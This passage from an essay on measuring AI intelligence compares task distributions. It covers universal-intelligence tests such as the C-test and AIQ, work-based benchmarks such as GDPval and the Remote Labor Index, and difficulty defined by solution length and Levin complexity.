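Unlike $K$, this measure is computable, because finding its value takes a finite, though enormous, search. If a 30-bit program prints a string in 1,024 steps, its total is 40, and only programs shorter than 40 bits that run for fewer than $2^{40}$ steps could have a lower total.

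Other testers avoid measuring complexity. They write programs by tossing coins and run them, so a plain average of the results already includes the weights.

### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo designed the C-test in the late 1990s, before Legg and Hutter published their definition. The test-taker continues a series of letters, as in an IQ test, but a computer generates the series and calculates its $Kt$. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. The next letter is g, because the series alternates between letters that step backwards (a, z, y, x) and letters that skip forwards (a, c, e, g).

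Since any series can continue in more than one way, Hernández-Orallo kept only series whose shortest pattern had no exceptions and no competing pattern of similar complexity. This also reduces the answers' dependence on the reference machine but doesn't remove it.

People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on a standard IQ test. But in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed that a fairly simple program could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test measures at most part of intelligence. In people, skill at continuing series tends to go with other abilities, so testing it can indicate those abilities too, but a program can have this skill without the others.

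In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) add that a series gives the test-taker nothing to explore. The calculations also take a lot of computing power. Finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than two trillion programs.

### Environments that can tell agents apart

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted an interactive test, but many simple environments give the same rewards whatever the agent does. They therefore keep only *reward-sensitive* environments, in which the agent always has at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. The agent may still make an irreversible mistake, as long as its later choices affect its rewards. The heaven-and-hell environment fails this condition because no action after the first affects the rewards.

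They also require *balanced* environments, where rewards lie between −1 and 1 and an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero. A clearly positive average therefore means that the agent did better than chance. They drop Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward, which doesn't suit a test that reports average reward per step. If the total can't exceed 1, the average over 1,000 steps can't exceed 0.001, and longer episodes push every agent's average towards zero.

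Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also count running time in an environment's complexity, so that test-takers don't wait hours for a response. They measure running time by the environment's slowest response during the episode.

Choosing how complex the environments should be is harder. Very simple ones recur often in a random sample and reveal little about the agent. Complex ones need long episodes, since an agent that hasn't yet seen enough of the pattern scores no better than a random one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's *anytime test* adapts to the test-taker's level and gives a score whenever the tester stops it. The score becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. They intended it for animals, people and machines of any speed. But test-takers of different ability face different environments, so comparing them fairly depends on knowing how hard each environment is.

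### Twenty people and a Q-learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test, without the adaptive part, to people and to *Q-learning*. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings in each situation. It resembles Legg and Hutter's table learner, but its estimates also include discounted later rewards.

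Each exercise took place in a space of three to nine cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved through the cells by repeating the same fixed sequence of actions, and left rewards (Good) or penalties (Evil) where they went. The player could see everything but had to work out which character was which. The characters were shown as neutral symbols, because a symbol like a skull and crossbones would have told people which one was Evil. Twenty people from a university department each played seven exercises, 350 steps in all, and a Q-learning agent did the same exercises.

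Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant, but a sample of 20 people is too small to show that the two were equal. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09, so the results are consistent with a small human advantage on these exercises but not a large one. Both did worse when the characters' sequence of actions was harder to compress, with correlations of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

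Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they conclude that the test was not general enough. Several parts of the design could be responsible. Good and Evil followed their loops regardless of what the player did, and the researchers used a fixed list of sizes, from three cells to nine, instead of drawing sizes from the universal distribution. They had also tried 400 settings of Q-learning on environments of this kind and kept the best. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns suited an algorithm better than a person.

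The measure itself may also be at fault. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether people would score much higher on it than some learning algorithms, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues think the deeper problem may lie in the universal distribution. It favours very simple patterns, and they argue that it allows no rich interaction even in environments with a high $K$. They would give more weight to environments where a player builds on earlier knowledge or deals with others who react.

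If people and Q-learning really had similar universal intelligence, the definition would be a poor match for what most people mean by "intelligence". This experiment differs too much from the definition to show that they do. A better test would put people and programs into environments drawn from a universal machine, for much longer episodes. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) instead added agents of different intelligence that cooperate or compete.

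### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness stay closer to the original formula. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, is an agent's average reward over randomly drawn programs in BF, a programming language with eight commands. The commands move a pointer along a row of cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, read input, write output, and mark the start and end of a loop. They add a ninth command that writes a random symbol.

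In each cycle, the program can read the agent's past actions. The first symbol it writes is the reward and the second is the observation. The program `,..` reads one action and writes it as both the reward and the observation. If the latest action comes first in the input, this environment gives the highest reward for the highest-numbered action, and an agent only has to discover that.

Some programs never finish a cycle, so Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in one, which leaves about 90% of programs. They also discard programs that don't both read and write. They run each program with and without an extra bit that reverses the sign of every reward, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero. They weight rewards equally throughout the episode, because a discount would give the least weight to the cycles in which the agent has learned most.

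They compared six agents. With episodes of 100,000 cycles, the order from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which scored zero.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), the basic form of Q-learning.
4. Q(λ), a more general form of Q-learning.
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI.

This is the order Legg and Veness expected, although they had searched for the settings that worked best on the test. In shorter episodes, every learning agent scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer came first because its more complex model of the environment takes longer to learn. The other agents kept their order. Episode length, which the environments determine under Legg and Hutter's definition, therefore determined whether the most sophisticated agent came first.

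Small changes to the language mattered much less. The results stayed qualitatively the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, enlarged the observations, swapped the positions of reward and observation, and raised the computing limit. But every variant was still a version of BF. Legg and Veness expect a Lisp-like machine to favour environments built from lists and a Prolog-like machine to favour logical rules, and they describe their result as a single data point. It is consistent with the hope that simple, natural machines produce similar rankings, but testing that would require a second language.

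Simple environments dominated the sampled BF programs less than they do in an illustration by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, where environments of four bits or fewer have about 95% of the weight. Programs of ten symbols or fewer made up almost 40% of the BF environments, and a substantial share had 20 symbols or more. Many of the environments looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness once programs reached about 30 symbols. To reduce the noise in their estimates, they ran extra programs of 20 to 40 symbols and then weighted each group's results by its true share, which leaves the task distribution unchanged.

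### Games drawn by description length

Schaul and colleagues proposed sampling games instead of arbitrary programs. A *game description language* replaces the reference machine, and games with short descriptions and short running times are more likely to be sampled. If a game has a fixed computer opponent, the opponent's program counts towards the game's complexity, so chess against Deep Blue is more complex than chess against a program that picks moves at random.

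In this design, an agent has a fixed amount of time for each game. It can practise for as much of that time as it chooses, exploring without its mistakes lowering its score. It then switches irreversibly to an evaluation phase, where its score is the average over completed games. The design uses an average because an agent could build up a large total by playing very fast and badly.

The choice of language affects how much weight a game gets. Noughts and crosses takes two pages to describe in the language of Stanford University's game-playing competition but six lines in Ludi, a language made for board games. Ludi can't describe games like Pac-Man, so they would have a weight of zero. Schaul and colleagues accept such a bias in return for tasks that people already understand and care about, and suggest several competitions with different languages.

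One objection is that most random games would be meaningless. They reply that every agent will fail the impossible games and every reasonable agent will learn the trivial ones, so the interesting games will decide the ranking. That is right if all agents play the same games, but the impossible and trivial ones still use up testing time, and a short test might contain very few games that separate the agents.

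### Language models that write programs

Program length affects which tasks come up in the tests above, but in *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), finding a short program is the task. A language model receives a sequence of bytes and has to write the shortest program it can that prints the sequence. Testers can compare models by the lengths of their correct programs without knowing $K$.

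The sequences were 128-byte pieces of Wikipedia text, human DNA and recorded speech in three formats. Yoran and colleagues also generated synthetic sequences with random programs, favouring short programs. The table gives the share of correct programs and their average length relative to the same data compressed with gzip, a common file compressor. A ratio above 1 means gzip compressed the data better.

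| Data | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: length ratio | Llama 3.1 405B: correct | Llama 3.1 405B: length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, 16-bit | 69.5% | 1.34 | 35.6% | 1.66 |
| Audio, 8-bit | 36.4% | 1.43 | 15.0% | 1.66 |
| Audio, main features only | 83.8% | 1.33 | 29.6% | 1.58 |
| DNA | 50.3% | 1.73 | 24.8% | 2.06 |
| Text | 54.2% | 1.94 | 6.5% | 3.17 |
| Synthetic | 44.7% | 1.65 | 33.3% | 2.18 |

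A program counts as correct even if it just contains the whole sequence and prints it. Yoran and colleagues inspected samples of correct programs and found that more than 95% of those for natural data repeated the input in some form, compared with 20% for synthetic data. GPT-4o's 83.8% therefore mostly measures careful copying. The length ratios are more informative, and they show that neither model beat gzip on any kind of data. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which compresses the programs with gzip even though gzip isn't well suited to short Python programs.

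Yoran and colleagues also trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a million pairs of synthetic sequences and the programs that generate them. It wrote correct programs for 92.5% of new synthetic sequences, and these programs were 0.56 times the length of the gzip version. On real data, its programs were correct at most 0.1% of the time. Based on the synthetic results alone, it would rank far above GPT-4o.

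Short sequences are a further problem because they contain less structure. Gzip compressed 8-bit audio to 62% of its original size when given 128 bytes at a time, but to 40% when given a million. The models, however, did worse on longer sequences. In a separate sample of 8-bit audio, Llama's share of correct programs fell from 47% at 16 bytes to 14% at 128. Yoran and colleagues see longer sequences as a way to keep the test hard as models improve. Both models in the table date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems.

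King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* describes SuperARC, a 2025 benchmark from a team led by Hector Zenil. The benchmark uses compression and a form of probability to look for the most likely explanations, and is meant to avoid the human-focused assumptions of other tests. The team concluded that the leading language models at the time, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen, were far from AGI. This is the university's account of its own researchers' work, and the conclusion depends on whether general intelligence requires the kind of compression they tested. The Q-learning experiment is a reason for caution, because its test was also meant to avoid favouring humans but failed to distinguish people from a simple algorithm.

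## Task distributions drawn from human work and abilities

A test that avoids favouring humans gives little indication of whether a high scorer would be useful to them. The alternative is to sample tasks from what people do. Testers have drawn on the jobs people hold, the projects they pay for, the requests they type into AI systems, and the mental abilities catalogued by psychologists. Scores differ greatly between these sources. In February 2026, the best score was 74% on a test built from occupations and 4% on one built from freelance projects.

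### Occupations chosen by pay

The 74% comes from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose its occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they picked the five or so mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They had a language model label every task listed in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each job involves, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, with tasks weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

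Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a client. Graders from the same occupation compare the AI's output with a professional's, without being told which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

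Wages determine which occupations are included but not how much each one counts. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, so each gets 1/44 of the weight, however many people do the job. The benchmark leaves out manual work and anything that needs extensive tacit knowledge, private data, proprietary software or communication between people. Its prompts also include all the context the system needs, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length.

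How much human work a set of tasks covers depends on how finely one divides the work. The 220 tasks OpenAI has published cover 63% of O\*NET's 41 broad work activities, but only 14% of the 1,470 specific tasks in the same comparison.

At launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, at 47.6%. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) give GPT-5.2 Pro 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties. More recently, *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* puts Claude Opus 5 at 1861 Elo on version 2 of GDPval-AA, the adaptation that Artificial Analysis runs, over 100 points above Claude Fable 5. Brand and Burnham described the adaptation as using an AI judge that compares models only with each other. If it still works that way, the Elo score can't be converted into a win rate against professionals.

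### Projects that clients paid for

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from work that freelancers had already done. They started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and judged 43 suitable. They bought past projects from freelancers in those categories, added some from elsewhere, and ended up with 240 projects in 23 categories. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

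The index excludes physical work, teamwork, contact with clients and results that take time to judge, such as search engine rankings. Evaluators must also be able to view the output in a web browser, which Brand and Burnham think is why the index leans towards multimedia.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing because AI can already do many of those projects, so they would provide little information. This makes sense for comparing systems, but it makes the automation rate underestimate how much freelance work AI can do. If writing were 10% of the work and a system completed half of it, a rate of 15.8% on everything else would become 19.2% overall.

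The automation rate gives each project equal weight, but Mazeika and colleagues also report the total price of the projects each system completed. Grok 4 completed five projects worth $858, and GPT-5 completed four worth $1,180, so the choice of weights can change which system ranks higher even with the same projects and judges. This is weak evidence about the two models, because one project either way would also have changed their order.

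The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results, which are 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, but the difference is much smaller than the standard error of about 2.4 percentage points for 240 projects. The best system scored 2.5% when the benchmark launched. Some of the rise may come from better testing conditions, because early runs had a one-hour limit, while the new ones allowed up to 24 hours and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work.

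The difference in tasks helps explain the gap between 74% and 4% in February. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks that take a professional about seven hours each. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of animation, product design, audio and similar projects that average 29 hours each, and models were generally weaker at images and sound than at text. Both benchmarks sample digital work that people pay for, so knowing that tasks are "economically valuable" is far from enough to predict a model's score on them.

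### Records of what users ask for

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which describes how people use its models. For the first edition, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*) sampled conversations from Claude's free and Pro users, but not its business customers, and had Claude match each conversation to the closest O\*NET task. Each conversation counts once, regardless of the size of the task.

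The index provides task weights, not a capability score. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 37.2% of the conversations, but only 3.4% of US workers have jobs in that group. Suppose one model scores 0.9 on those tasks and 0.5 on all others, while another scores 0.6 on everything. The first model averages 0.65 with the usage weights, which puts it ahead of the second, but only 0.51 with the employment weights, which puts it behind.

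To get a score, a tester also needs to know how often the system succeeds. The January 2026 edition of the index added Claude's estimates of whether conversations had succeeded, but success rates from real use are subject to selection bias because people stop asking for things that a system does badly. A model that can't draw gets few requests for drawings, so its weakness hardly affects the average. If it then learns to draw, users may bring it harder drawing tasks, and its success rate could fall even though it has improved.

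Patwardhan and colleagues call usage data a lagging indicator, because new technology can take years or decades to spread through an economy. A tester could reduce this problem by looking at tasks that people take to someone other than an AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, compares what people use ChatGPT for with what they hire freelancers to do.

### Ten abilities with equal weights

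*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from human cognitive abilities rather than from work. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from correlations among people's scores on many mental tests. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the score, and physical skills are excluded.

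On this scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both are now well behind the best models, so the scores are more useful for understanding the measure than for judging current systems. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

When all abilities on a list have equal weight, the overall score depends on how the list is divided. Three of the ten abilities concern memory, and GPT-5 earned 8 of the 30 points available for them. If those three were merged into one and the resulting eight abilities had equal weight, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to about 65%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, but they warn that a total can hide a crippling weakness, such as the kind of amnesia a system would have if it scored 90% overall and zero on memory storage.

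A list of human abilities may also not fit a machine. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that existing definitions of intelligence are too centred on humans, and that some words change meaning when applied to AI. One of Chen's examples is memory, which engineers can add to a computer but not to a person. A low score for memory storage might then mean that a model lacks an ability, or only that it lacks a component engineers could add.

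The abilities also relate to work less directly than the list might suggest. Mazeika and colleagues study the automation of an economy with many specialists, which they distinguish from the general abilities of one educated person. No single person could do all 240 of their projects well. But they trace many of the AI systems' failures to weaknesses in abilities on the list, such as the visual skills needed to notice that a building looks different in two drawings.

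### Goertzel's relevance weights

Legg and Hutter's formula can accommodate human relevance if the weights don't have to be $2^{-K}$. Ben Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, replaces them with two sets of weights, one for environments and one for the goals that an agent might have in each environment. Leaving out his separate treatment of time periods, his measure of *pragmatic general intelligence* is

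$$\Pi(p)=\sum_t\sum_g \nu(t)\,\gamma(g,t)\,V(p,t,g),$$

where $\nu(t)$ is the weight of environment $t$, $\gamma(g,t)$ is the weight of goal $g$ in that environment, and $V(p,t,g)$ is how well policy $p$ achieves the goal there. Suppose an office has a weight of 0.5. Within it, answering customers has a weight of 0.9 and sorting old files has 0.1. An agent that scores 0.8 on the first goal and 0.2 on the second adds $0.5 \times (0.72+0.02) = 0.37$ to its total.

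Separating goals from environments helps because simplicity can be a poor guide to which goals matter. In the same office, for example, one goal might be to write an invoice that the client will accept, and another to write one whose digits add up to a multiple of seven. A few lines of code can check the second goal, but a program that checks the first would have to represent what clients expect. Weighting goals by simplicity therefore gives more weight, perhaps far more, to the pointless second goal.

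Goertzel's formula makes the choice of weights explicit but doesn't determine them, so whoever uses it has to justify the weights they choose. GDPval fits the formula, with equal weight on each task and one goal per task. Universal intelligence also fits it, apart from details such as the cap on total reward. Goertzel also defines an efficient version, which accounts for the computing resources an agent uses.

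### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (2011), Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues try to derive more realistic weights from a process of selection among agents. They object that, on many reference machines, an environment drawn from the universal distribution almost never contains another agent, whereas human and animal intelligence developed among competitors, partners and predators. They propose the *Darwin-Wallace distribution*, named after the discoverers of natural selection. Its environments contain other agents, and agents that did well in earlier rounds are more likely to appear in later ones.

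Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the idea. Suppose that at first 60% of opponents always play rock, 20% always play paper and 20% always play scissors. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. In each round, every group grows or shrinks in proportion to its average score. Always playing scissors scores 0.30 on average against the original opponents. After four rounds, 74% of opponents play paper, and always playing scissors scores 0.79. The best policy has changed because the mix of opponents has changed, even though the rules are as simple as before.

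The distribution is closer to human life than the universal one in this respect, but it isn't designed to reproduce human life specifically. Different starting agents or selection rules could lead to a world unlike ours. Its inventors acknowledge that it leaves many choices open and that nobody can compute it. As a practical substitute, they suggest building tests in stages, with agents that pass one level becoming part of the environment for agents attempting the next.

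GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out most of what the Darwin-Wallace distribution is meant to add. GDPval excludes communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and contact with clients. In this respect, tests drawn from human work can be less like ordinary human work than the more abstract Darwin-Wallace distribution is.

### A learner and an office assistant

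Suppose two systems are tested on small abstract worlds and on office tasks. The first, a learner, masters the worlds quickly but can hardly write a letter. It averages 0.9 on the worlds and 0.1 on the office tasks. The second, an assistant, does good office work but is slow to work out the rules of an unfamiliar world. It averages 0.4 on the worlds and 0.7 on the office tasks.

An office task has a long description on any ordinary reference machine, because its program has to include the files, the language they are in and a standard for judging the result. Complex environments together can have a fair amount of weight, but hardly any of them resemble an office. Suppose office tasks therefore get 0.1% of the weight that the two kinds of task share.

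| Weight on office tasks | Learner | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (simplicity-weighted) | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 45% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 100% (human-relevant) | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The first ranking orders systems by the reward we should expect them to earn in a world about which we know only that short programs are more likely. It would interest someone developing learning algorithms who accepts the defence of simplicity weights. An employer can use the last ranking to see which system does better on a known kind of work. Neither ranking is a good substitute for the other, and an average of the two would measure something different that few people are likely to need.

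Rigging the reference machine could also reverse the simplicity-weighted ranking. If a one-bit instruction started a simulated office, office tasks would get half the weight and the assistant would lead 0.55 to 0.50.

Chen judges definitions of intelligence by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to the ordinary concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be very exact but too far from what the word means. Universal intelligence does well on exactness once the machine is fixed. Human-relevant tests seem closer to what most people mean by a capable assistant, but they require many decisions that no short definition captures.

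### What a human-relevant score can tell us

The main advantage of human-relevant tasks is that people can interpret the scores. GDPval measures how often professionals rate a system's work as at least as good as another professional's. This gives managers usable information that a score summed over all computable environments doesn't. Patwardhan and colleagues add that testing capabilities directly can give evidence of economic effects before companies adopt the technology.

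Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but they argue that even near-perfect scores wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained. People would probably spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

Selecting occupations by total wages treats 300,000 people earning $100,000 the same as a million people earning $30,000. It gives no weight to unpaid care, however many hours people spend on it. The other sources also represent particular groups: Upwork's clients, Claude's users and well-educated adults. Patwardhan and colleagues call their benchmark a limited first version and plan to expand it. A stronger defence is that a test needs to cover only the work relevant to its purpose. A labour ministry could weight occupations by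 employment, and a hospital could sample its own paperwork. That defence seems right to me only for claims about that purpose, and it doesn't justify calling the result general capability.

AI is already changing the markets from which testers sample tasks. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork postings fell by 32% for writing and 20% for translation, based on a count of 2025 projects. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3% and the whole market by 19.1%, so the entry-level share shrank by about an eighth. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a UCLA working paper that found that demand fell by about 7% for the kinds of freelance work most exposed to language models. Not all of these figures isolate the effect of AI, but they show that a sample from 2024 would no longer match the market.

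If testers keep updating the task weights to match current spending, a system's success can lower its score. Suppose clients spend equal amounts on logos and floor plans, and a system can do all the logos but none of the floor plans. Its dollar-weighted score is 50%. If cheap AI logos then cut spending on logos by 80%, the score falls to 17%, although the system can do the same tasks as before.

Mazeika and colleagues avoid this with a measure called *autoflation*, which works like a consumer price index. It keeps the list of projects fixed and calculates how much cheaper the whole list becomes if the client always takes the cheapest acceptable version, human or AI. The logo-making system would then keep its credit, but the list gradually becomes out of date. They also argue that a system able to automate all current remote work, without having been fitted to the test, would probably have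 the general skills to take on new jobs. That is plausible for a system near 100%, but less so for one at 15.8%, whose successes may come from a few kinds of project.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate a task's value by multiplying the hours it takes by the median wage for the job. By this estimate, the typical task in the full set is worth $147 and the most valuable about $32,000. If the benchmark weighted tasks by value, that task would have 6% of the total weight, as much as 82 tasks have now. Wages and prices reflect scarcity and customers' incomes as well as importance, so a task that matters greatly to poor people may get little weight.

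A price also doesn't show how much harm a mistake could do. When experts reviewed the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a professional's work, they rated about 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The win rate counts a wrong diagnosis the same as an untidy spreadsheet. Defenders of prices can answer that prices at least record what people were willing to pay, whereas other weights often record only the tester's opinion. That is a reason to publish a dollar-weighted score next to an equally weighted one, as Mazeika and colleagues do. A separate count of dangerous failures would cover the harm that prices don't measure.

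**Tasks that no person does.** GDPval's reviewers had to confirm that another member of the occupation could complete each task, so the benchmark excludes anything beyond human ability. Genewein and colleagues cite AI systems that have ported a 500,000-line codebase to another programming language in under two weeks and drafted patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. No one person could work at that speed, and ordinary jobs include little or no work of this kind.

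Both benchmarks leave some room to measure performance above the human level. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the professionals' work with work from increasingly strong models, and the Remote Labor Index has an Elo scale on which humans are fixed at 1,000 and AI systems can score higher. But these methods only extend the range of quality measured on tasks that people already do. A tester could add new tasks that don't need a human answer, such as finding a new mathematical proof that a program can check. These tasks would be hard to weight, because no one has yet held a job doing them or set a price for them.

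## Difficulty as the length and running time of a solution

A tester can rank tasks by difficulty even if nobody has ever been paid to do them. Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the length of a task's description, which they distinguished from its difficulty. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) instead measures difficulty by the length of the solution. The two lengths are the same in the C-test, because the pattern that generates a series of letters is also what the test-taker has to find. They differ when a system has to act in an environment.

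Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. A policy is *acceptable* if its expected score reaches a threshold $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The difficulty of task $t$ is the length in bits of the shortest acceptable policy:

$$h(t)=\min_p\{\,\text{length}(p) : V(p,t)\ge 1-\varepsilon\,\}.$$

An environment that always gives the full reward has the lowest possible difficulty. If an environment never gives any reward, no policy is acceptable and the difficulty is infinite.

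### Moving the threshold

A task's difficulty has no value until someone sets the threshold. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) uses an example from research on dolphins and sea lions. The animal sees two panels of dots and has to choose the one with fewer. The dots vary in size, so the darker panel doesn't always have more of them. One simple program does the task without counting. It picks random points on each panel and chooses the panel where fewer of them land on a dot.

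| Policy | Share of correct choices |
|---|---|
| Always choose left | 50% |
| 1 random point per panel | 57.5% |
| 10 points | 74.6% |
| 50 points | 85.0% |
| 100 points | 86.8% |

With a threshold of 50%, "always choose left" is acceptable and the task is trivial. At 80%, which many animal studies require, a program that uses ten points fails, but fifty points are enough. At 95%, even a hundred points aren't enough, and an acceptable program might have to recognise the dots and count them.

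Hernández-Orallo thinks the exact threshold matters little, because a tester can rescale the scores of any task and then use a threshold of 0.5 for all of them. But rescaling only makes the choice of threshold part of the scoring rule, where it is harder to see.

### Short programs that take forever

The length of a solution alone hardly distinguishes throwing a hundred points from throwing a million, since the larger number takes only a few more bits to write. The problem is much worse in chess. A program that follows every line of play to the end would play perfectly, and it would be short because the rules of chess are short. Chess would therefore count as an easy game by length alone, even though no computer could finish running the program.

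Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, proves a general version of this. A program that contains a description of the environment can simulate every possible policy and use the best one. The shortest optimal policy is therefore never much longer than the environment's description plus the bits needed to write down the episode's length. If difficulty were measured by the length of that policy, no task with simple rules could be very difficult.

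The remedy is Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of running time to length. For a task, it is the lowest such total among the acceptable policies. Suppose exactly three programs are acceptable for some task:

| Program | Length | Running time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search | 12 bits | $2^{40}$ steps | 12 + 40 = 52 |
| Method | 20 bits | $2^{10}$ steps | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| Lookup table | 200 bits | 4 steps | 200 + 2 = 202 |

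The brute-force search is the shortest solution, so measuring by length alone gives the task a difficulty of 12. If only running time counted, the best solution would be the lookup table. Under Levin complexity, the best solution is the method, with a difficulty of 30, because it is eight bits longer than the brute-force search but about a billion times faster. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the brute-force search takes 18 minutes and the method takes a microsecond. Brute force would have the lowest total only if the method were longer than 42 bits.

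### Levin's universal search

The sum of a program's length and the logarithm of its running time is roughly the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find the program by trial and error. There are roughly $2^L$ programs of length $L$. If each one gets $S$ steps, the search takes about $2^L \times S$ steps, and the logarithm of that is $L+\log_2 S$.

Leonid Levin's *universal search* does this without knowing $L$ or $S$ in advance. In phase $i$, it runs every program of length $L \le i$ for $2^{i-L}$ steps, including the steps needed to check the result. If none succeeds, each of these programs gets twice as many steps in phase $i+1$. The 20-bit method gets its $2^{10}$ steps in phase 30, whereas the brute-force program would not get enough steps until phase 52. By Kraft's inequality, phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps, so the whole search takes at most $2^{31}$ steps, or about two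 billion.

A blind search requires this much effort, but a real system can do better if the task includes hints. In Hernández-Orallo's example, the system must produce a long fixed text and is shown the correct text after each attempt. If it gets one attempt, it needs a program that contains the text, perhaps in compressed form. If it gets many, a short program that copies the text it was last shown is acceptable. The difficulty of a task therefore depends on how many attempts the system gets and whether it can remember them.

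### The cost of checking

Levin's search assumes that one run is enough to check a program. If a task involves chance, a good policy sometimes fails and a bad one sometimes succeeds, so the search has to repeat the trial. Hernández-Orallo estimates the number of trials as

$$n \approx \frac{z^2\sigma^2}{(r-\text{threshold})^2},$$

where $r$ is the policy's average score, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its scores, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. He then adds $\log_2 n$ to the difficulty.

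Suppose the threshold is 50% and the 20-bit method succeeds 60% of the time. Confirming that it is acceptable takes about 92 trials, which raises its total from 30 to 36.5. A 15-bit program with the same running time starts with a Levin total of only 25. But if it succeeds just 51% of the time, confirming it takes about 9,600 trials and raises its total to 38.2, so the longer program takes less computation to find and check. The formula is rough because it assumes that trials are independent and their averages are normally distributed. The first assumption fails if the system learns between trials.

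### What Levin complexity leaves out

**Prior knowledge.** Solomonoff's *conceptual jump size* is the time needed to produce and test a solution, divided by the probability that the solver's search assigns to it. If the probability is $2^{-L}$, the logarithm of the jump size is the Levin total again. But the probability depends on what the solver already knows. If solving earlier problems gave it a subroutine that shortens the 20-bit method to 5 bits, the jump size falls from $2^{30}$ to $2^{15}$. Levin complexity on a fixed reference machine does not reflect this change. François Chollet's measure of generalization difficulty is also meant to capture it.

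Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, estimate how much a trained language model shortens the solution to a task. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score, and let the program use the model's weights without counting them toward its length. They tested three open models on school mathematics, translation and following instructions, and found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. After pretraining alone, the models could also reach strong scores, but getting the most out of them typically took programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Further training made these programs far shorter.

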